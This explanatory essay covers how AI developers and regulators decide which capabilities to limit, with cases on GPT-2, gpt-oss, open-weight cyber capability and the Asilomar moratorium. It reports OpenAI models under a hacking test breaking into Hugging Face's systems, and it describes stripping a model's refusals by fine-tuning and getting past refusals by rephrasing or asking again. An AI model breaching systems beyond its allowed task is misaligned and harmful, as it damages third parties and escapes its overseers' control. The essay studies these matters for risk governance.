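# Where to draw the line in AI development: how researchers and institutions decide which capabilities are too risky to pursue

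## Kinds of limit on AI development and the terms used to describe them

A limit on AI development is a decision that a system should not exist, or that its developer may train, use or release it only under certain conditions. The decision usually concerns a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and is rarely a simple yes or no. For example, a developer with a partly trained model that may turn out to be good at breaking into computer systems can stop training or continue. It can let its own engineers use the model, give access to a few security firms, open it to everyone, or publish the model itself for anyone to copy.

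On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own rules call Critical. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it was still holding back some experimental training runs while planning a general release, with the advanced cyber functions reserved for a small group of testers. OpenAI therefore applied separate limits to the model's internal use, training and release.

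### From research project to open weights

The earliest point to set a limit is when choosing which research projects to start. If nobody starts the work, nobody can steal or misuse the result. But evidence is also scarcest at this stage, because nobody can test a model that hasn't been built, so the people deciding have to guess at both the harm and the benefit. Their decision binds only those who accept it, and another group may do the same work. The decision is easy to reverse, since the project can start a year later, though that year of work is lost.

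Developers can also limit a model's abilities by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes this as useful, including for models that anyone will be able to download, because models trained this way also resist later attempts to train the harmful ability in. However, curators make mistakes, and the method is hard to scale. Adding omitted material in later training is easier than removing an ability the model has already learned, because the effects of current "unlearning" methods may not last and can extend to other abilities.

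Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Delaying or capping pretraining holds back a range of abilities, both wanted and unwanted, because a general-purpose model acquires them together. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, so existing models can keep improving while the next one is delayed or capped.

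Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. At this stage developers also work on alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The reason for a limit this early is that a model in training may already be running code and using tools. The developer can restart a paused run or discard a bad version of the model, but it cannot undo what the model has already done to other people's computers.

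Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will operate there first. Limits on release do not prevent harm at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to Fortune (2026) OpenAI did not know for a week. Outsiders know even less about what happens inside a company, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties mostly begin when a developer releases a system externally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of the models they run internally. Internal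 controls also require computation, and OpenAI said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much as the activity it monitored.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed, through staged, hosted and cloud-based access, to downloadable and fully open. Staged release means making a model available in steps, to more people or in more capable versions, while watching for harm, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Structured access means keeping the model on the developer's servers, so that the developer can monitor users and cut them off. Users can still give others access by sharing their screens or passwords, and the model itself can leak. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but according to Solaiman the model leaked 12 days later.

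A developer that opens a hosted model to the whole public can still withdraw it, but more people will be looking for a way around its protections. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Withdrawing the service stops further use but does not erase what people have already learned or made with it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes this from full openness, where the developer also publishes the training data, the source code and everything else. The weights alone are often enough for misuse. Users can switch off the content filters, and the developer has little means of tracking what they do. Large models need expensive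 hardware, which prevents some people from running them. But the developer cannot recall the copies, so if it later discovers a danger, it can only warn people.

### Measuring what a model adds

Setting a limit at any of these stages requires finding out what the model can do. A capability evaluation tests this, for instance by asking the model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A high score shows that the model can do the task under test conditions, but not that a criminal would be better off with the model than without it.

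Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance at a harmful task compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by comparing a group given the model with a group given only the other tools. In an invented example, if 12 of 40 novices complete the task with the model and 6 of 40 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company policy for drawing its line at "material uplift" without specifying how much counts as material.

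The result depends heavily on the comparison group. If the second group is allowed to use an older model that anyone can download, and 11 of them succeed, the new model adds only 2.5 points. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools, so a developer can truthfully say that a dangerous model adds little risk if equally dangerous ones are already available.

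A safeguard lowers risk without removing the capability. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, and protecting the weights against theft. Company policies commonly require a capability evaluation before safeguards are added and some account of the remaining risk afterwards. That account may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model that can write dangerous exploits is safe enough for vetted testers because it refuses nearly all harmful requests, monitors catch most of the rest, and only those testers have access. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a safety case for vetted testers does not justify release to the general public.

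### Five kinds of limit

The most common kind of limit in company policies is the capability threshold, a stated ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt once a model has it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Companies attach different consequences to their thresholds. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, Meta's "high" level meant no release and its "critical" level meant an end to development, while Amazon would still publicly deploy a model that reached its threshold if adequate safeguards were in place.

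A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which an activity is not acceptable. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because the amount of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can defend itself. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, so the paper recommends that companies first decide what level of risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and base their decisions mostly on those capabilities.

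Compute thresholds are much cruder. They apply rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers can calculate the figure before training begins, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

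Some limits apply to how people use a system rather than to what it can do. A prohibited use is an application that a law or contract forbids. The AI Act, for example, bans scoring people on their social behaviour where this leads to unjustified treatment. "Red line" is a broader term for a capability or use that advocates of the limit want forbidden whatever the safeguards.

Finally, there are limits on pace. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it in research to improve future models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. A limit on pace can also use a threshold from another kind of limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief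 scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts held-out text (lower is better). Developers would not cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. They would need, among other things, monitorability, which is how well people or tools can tell from a model's outputs and reasoning what it is doing and why.

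### Who decides

Individual researchers often see a problem before anyone else does and can refuse to work on the project, but their careers reward results, and one person's refusal seldom stops it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

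A company's leadership knows the most, including unpublished test results and the consequences of waiting, but it also has the strongest reasons to go ahead. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies are tempted to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. Setting the threshold beforehand reduces that temptation but increases the temptation to produce a low estimate.

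A review board, inside or outside the company, does not have to ship the product. It may lean towards refusal, since its members would take the blame for a disaster but hear little about benefits lost by refusing. If the company pays for or appoints the board, the pressure may instead be to approve. Either way, the board depends on what applicants choose to show it. One proposed remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the idea but finds that the companies have not given the full access they promised.

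States can compel companies to comply, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk society should bear. But governments know little about how developers test and monitor their models, legislation is slow, and a government that sees AI as a contest between nations has a reason not to slow developers down. Amodei has nevertheless asked for mandatory government testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. He later asked for a power to halt development.

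### Two errors and where to put the cut-off

Anyone making these decisions can err by allowing something harmful or by stopping something that would have done good. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes that companies adopt rough commitments early and revise them often, which makes both mistakes easier to correct. The same tension exists within a single product, as when OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

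In this invented example of the trade-off, a developer is considering 100 models for release, of which 20 would do serious harm and 80 would not. A test gives each model a danger score, and the developer withholds every model that scores above a cut-off. The test is imperfect, so some harmful models score low and some harmless ones score high. Withholding a harmless model always counts as a loss of 1 unit. The last three columns give the total loss from both errors as the loss from releasing a harmful model increases.

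| Cut-off | Harmful models released | Harmless models withheld | Total if a harmful release costs 1 | Total if it costs 3 | Total if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strict) | 1 | 40 | 41 | 43 | **50** |
| Middle | 5 | 12 | 17 | **27** | 62 |
| High (lenient) | 12 | 2 | **14** | 38 | 122 |

The best cut-off depends only on how much a harmful release counts relative to a wrongly withheld model. When the two count equally, the lenient cut-off gives the lowest total. When a harmful release counts three times as much, the middle one does, and at ten times the strict one does, even though it withholds half of the harmless models. If a harmful release still counts as 10 but a wrongly withheld model now counts as 5, the totals for the lenient, middle and strict cut-offs are 210, 110 and 130, so the middle one is best again. With these numbers, the strict cut-off is best when a harmful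 release counts more than seven times as much as a wrongly withheld model, and the lenient one is best when it counts less than about 1.4 times as much.

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the limit, because they can weigh the harm of withholding a harmless model differently from the harm of releasing a harmful one. A developer loses revenue when it withholds a harmless model, but much of the damage from a harmful one falls on outsiders. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a more lenient cut-off than a government should. Open weights make a wrong release more harmful because nobody can correct it. A better test would reduce both kinds of error, and safeguards can make some harmful models fit to release. Nobody has reliable figures for comparing these harms, and Bengio and colleagues observe that company frameworks, unlike risk management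 in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds.

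## Releasing model weights: GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to judge the danger beforehand. OpenAI has explained two such decisions in detail. In 2019 it released the language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, it trained test versions of the model for dangerous tasks to see how bad the worst case would be. Both decisions rested partly on a comparison with models already available, a method whose weakness shows only over a series of releases.

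### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more, but even on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

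OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, which announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, named four misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The post did not measure how much GPT-2 would help with any of them. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a much smaller version with a technical paper. It set no timetable for releasing the larger versions, but planned to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, OpenAI announced a plan for a staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revised stance.

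| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners on misuse and benefits; several outside groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the August model's; no strong evidence of misuse |

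Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research institutions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's report on the whole process, includes the results.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University studied whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, had it write the rest, and picked the best attempts by hand, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the hand-picking with an automatic filter, which is closer to what a spammer would do. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter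 model and 6.91 for the largest. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

OpenAI drew two lessons from this research. In August, the high credibility of the text made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. In November, the small difference between the two largest models made it more willing to release the largest. The lessons are compatible because the first concerns how persuasive the text already was, and the second concerns how much more persuasive it would become. Only the second was relevant to whether OpenAI should release the largest model.

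GPT-2's text was harder to detect than the accuracy figures suggest. OpenAI's simplest detector identified unrestricted text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with only 74%, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need 99.9% or more. On a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts. It would also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 others.

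OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring forums and websites with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no working tools and little sign that these people had the skills to build any. They attributed much of this discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They also acknowledged that monitoring could not detect skilled groups such as state agencies, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology.

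In its November announcement, OpenAI also said that publishing the full model would help researchers working on detection, that others had released larger language models since August, and that it wanted to give later developers an example of a complete staged release to learn from. Nine months without visible misuse does not show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable for spammers to bother with, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more coherent.

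### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern who was impressed by the model, discusses this accusation. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have published, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. That criticism was fair in February, since the credibility and detection studies came later. The press coverage also had a downside that OpenAI could measure in the forum discussions it set off.

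Withholding weights also slows research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some research on how models work and on their safety requires the weights. Researchers also cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the company retires it, and a hosted model's safety filters can make some studies impossible, such as simulations of online behavior that include abusive users. OpenAI's four partners could work with the larger versions of GPT-2, but everyone else had to wait.

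Another objection was that withholding the model would not work. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. None of them had yet published a model with the full 1.5 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. But a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could. The delay therefore kept a comparable model from the public for some months at most, and only because several groups chose to cooperate.

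OpenAI had expected others to replicate the model. Its February post called the decision to withhold it an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and argued that withholding would at least reduce the number of groups able to publish such a model and give the field time to discuss its rules. The purpose was to establish a practice before more dangerous models arrived. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. One, *OpenAI*, appealed to the company to release the model. Another, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered misuse before releasing their work. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out arguments for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

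Some developers copied the practice. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their text generator GROVER in steps, and the company AI21 published only a version of its model as large as those already public. But OpenAI decided for itself who got early access, how long each stage lasted and what counted as enough evidence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed having a neutral "staged release board" choose early testers, partly so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

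### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman, who defined the six levels of access, was the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report before moving to Hugging Face. The levels describe how control of a model shifts from its developer to everyone else.

| Level of access | Example | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Read what the developer publishes about it | Everything |
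| Staged | GPT-2 during 2019 | Study the versions released so far | When the next stage comes |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Enter requests and see the results | Who has access, filters, monitoring |
| Cloud-based | GPT-3 | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes adapt it | Who has access, limits on use, monitoring |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Run, study and alter the model | Only the parts it has kept back, such as training data |
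| Fully open | BLOOM | Examine and reuse the data and code as well | Almost nothing |

Releases further down the table make outside audits and research easier, but they also make misuse harder to control. They spread power more widely too. Solaiman stresses that when a few large Western companies keep their models closed, they decide what counts as acceptable output for users elsewhere. A developer can make a model more open at any time, as OpenAI did when it let outside software use its image generator DALL·E 2 after seven months of hosted access.

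The scheme can be used to compare developers' choices, but it does not specify which level suits a particular model. Solaiman found that limited access had become more common since GPT-2. Language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Caution is one explanation, but companies also withhold parts of their systems to protect trade secrets and stay ahead of competitors, so the trend does not show that OpenAI's example had persuaded them.

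### gpt-oss and the worst case

Developers of open-weight models commonly reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can change. Their team at OpenAI therefore tried to modify gpt-oss as a capable attacker would before releasing it.

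The imagined attacker had technical skill, specialised data and perhaps millions of dollars for computation, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and gave them tools such as a web browser.

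The team compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the level at which the company's rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it scored one point higher. It did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The modified model was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most of the biology tests another open model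 already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

The extra training in cybersecurity achieved very little. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the modified model improved only within the margin of error and still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints from the testers. Most failures came from managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but so many failures on someone else's live network would attract attention.

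OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models without advancing them substantially, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights in August 2025. The study had two main weaknesses. First, the team did not give the competing open models the same harmful training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them, which strengthens the conclusion that the addition was small. Second, its own training data were limited and its tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. This weakens the claim that the model was below the High threshold. An attacker could also restore biological material that OpenAI had left out of the original training, and use methods invented later.

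Even so, this was much better evidence than OpenAI had in February 2019. The company tested its worry directly, compared the results with a stated level of danger and published the scores. But it also designed the study, ran most of it and made the release decision itself.

### Judging a release by what it adds

Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the comparison with existing models because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after release. This is the marginal-risk argument, which Kapoor and colleagues turned into a six-step procedure. They applied it to two cases, including the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

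1. *Identify the threat.* Individuals or online groups make such images of people they know or of public figures.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* People had long done this with Photoshop, and one earlier automated tool had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. *Establish the existing defences.* Online platforms can take the pictures down, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals between them.
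4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Users can adapt open models to depict a particular person, and after that no skill is needed. There were already several documented cases of harm.
5. *Ask how easily society can defend itself against the addition.* Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. Authorities and platforms can still act against versions made for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.
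6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have robust protections, people will go on misusing the released ones, and may move to encrypted or anonymous services.

Here the added risk was considerable. Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six was enough on its own to show that open models had added to the danger, though this does not make them wrong.

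The sixth step turned out to matter for the cybersecurity case. The low estimate depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on greater capability not giving attackers the advantage. A report of October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, casts doubt on this reasoning. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone can study the fix in the meantime to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders had found and repaired these flaws first, but users had not yet received the repairs. An assessment of marginal risk can therefore become outdated while the released model is still in circulation.

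A more basic problem appears when developers make the comparison repeatedly. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people a year attempt a type of attack, and 50 succeed with existing tools. Each new open model enables 30 more to succeed than the last. The developers have agreed to publish any model that adds no more than 40 successful attackers.

| Open models released | Successful attacks a year | Added by the latest model | Added since the start |
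|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | – |
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 200 | 30 | 150 |
| 6 | 230 | 30 | 180 |
| 10 | 350 | 30 | 300 |

Every release passes the test, yet after ten releases, seven times as many attacks succeed as before the first. This can happen even if the developers are careful and honest. If two companies take turns releasing models, each can truthfully say that its new model adds little to the risk from the other's last one. A limit measured from the starting point, such as no more than 150 attacks above the original 50, would have stopped the sixth model.

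The marginal test is a sound way to judge a single release. Refusing the sixth model prevents only 30 attacks, since the other 200 will happen anyway, and society loses everything useful the model would have done. If a competitor is about to publish something equivalent, refusal only delays those 30. But the test fails as a rule for all releases because it leaves out the total number of attacks. A fixed limit takes that total into account, though it works only if the other developers keep to it as well.

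The total also depends on how fast the releases come. Suppose that between one release and the next, defenders learn to prevent 20 of the attacks. Each release then adds 10 attacks instead of 30, and after ten releases the total is 150 rather than 350. If releases come twice as fast and defenders have time to prevent only 10 attacks between them, the total is 250. The fifth step of the procedure, which concerns new defences, therefore depends partly on the pace of releases.

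A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can make almost any final step look small by dividing the release into enough stages. GPT-2 is a small real example, though nothing terrible followed its release. OpenAI justified the last stage by the model's gain of just 0.19 points in credibility over the one it had published three months earlier. The gain over the May model was 0.84 points.

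Wallace and colleagues warn that their own method could miss a series of open releases that reaches dangerous levels without any single clear jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also says that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm a model will do later, because other people can go on modifying it. But it reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and this threshold also rises as closed models improve. As closed models become more dangerous, open models that stay some months behind them do too, without ever qualifying for that testing.

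### How far open models trail in late 2026

A closed developer's restrictions can keep an ability out of general circulation only until open models catch up. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, the best open models have been four months behind closed models on average since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch estimated the gap at about three months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6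 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also did little to improve the open models' performance on its tests, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. This does not necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations use different tests. A lag measured on past models also may not hold for newer ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim to know when open models will match them.

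*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed on average 17 of the 32 steps of the same network attack. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best US models 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The hardest part of a different test required models to take full control of a browser component through known flaws. Kimi K3 did not succeed on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models succeeded on 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

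The assessment came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot then published them under its own licence, TechInformed reported. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for criminals to ignore. Z.ai and DeepSeek have also published the weights of their leading models. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that asking again was enough to overcome the refusal. Price is little obstacle, since a full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

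Western companies helped to establish open release. Kapoor and colleagues counted Meta's Llama 2 and the models of the French company Mistral among the prominent open models of early 2024. Meta at first restricted access to the original Llama in 2023 but could not enforce the restriction. By the summer of 2026, the open models that AISI and its US counterpart singled out as the most capable at hacking all came from Chinese developers. Meta's rule against releasing models at its "high" level, or a similar limit at Mistral, would therefore not have prevented the release of models with those abilities.

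Open models are also useful for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

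## Biological AI models: withheld training data and review before research starts

OpenAI assessed the dangers of GPT-2 and gpt-oss after training them. In biology, researchers and governments have tried to set limits earlier, by postponing experiments, reviewing proposals before funding them, and leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data.

### The 1974 moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They could put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

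In April 1974, Berg met a small group of other leading biologists at MIT. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the group asked researchers to hold off on experiments with animal tumour viruses and on those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and the first voluntary one in the history of science.

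The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California. They replaced it with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment meant laboratory measures such as safety cabinets and restricted entry. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and the participants wanted the most dangerous ones postponed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, modeled its safety guidelines on the conference's recommendations. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk research.

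The moratorium was workable partly because it covered a short list of experiments that a biologist could recognise in advance, and because everyone knew that a conference would soon reconsider it. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work, and that the people asking them to wait were leaders in the field who were giving up experiments of their own. NIH could later make its guidelines a condition of funding. It could also relax them, and did so from the late 1970s as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development and cannot tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so Asilomar is an imperfect precedent for AI, though AI researchers often cite it.

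Critics object that the Asilomar organisers left topics including biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Nearly everyone involved in the decision was a scientist, and many wanted to do the experiments, although an accident could have harmed people who had no say. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily halted the riskier experiments at the city's universities. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting's wider implications controversial. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible within a few days, so a more inclusive meeting might have prolonged the moratorium considerably.

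### Reviewing pathogen research before funding it

Asilomar dealt with a new technique, but US policy since then has increasingly concerned experiments that make known pathogens more dangerous. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the public dispute over such experiments to 2011, when two NIH-funded projects altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in ways that let it spread through the air between ferrets. "Gain of function" covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Many such changes occur naturally, so the policies have had to define a narrower, dangerous kind.

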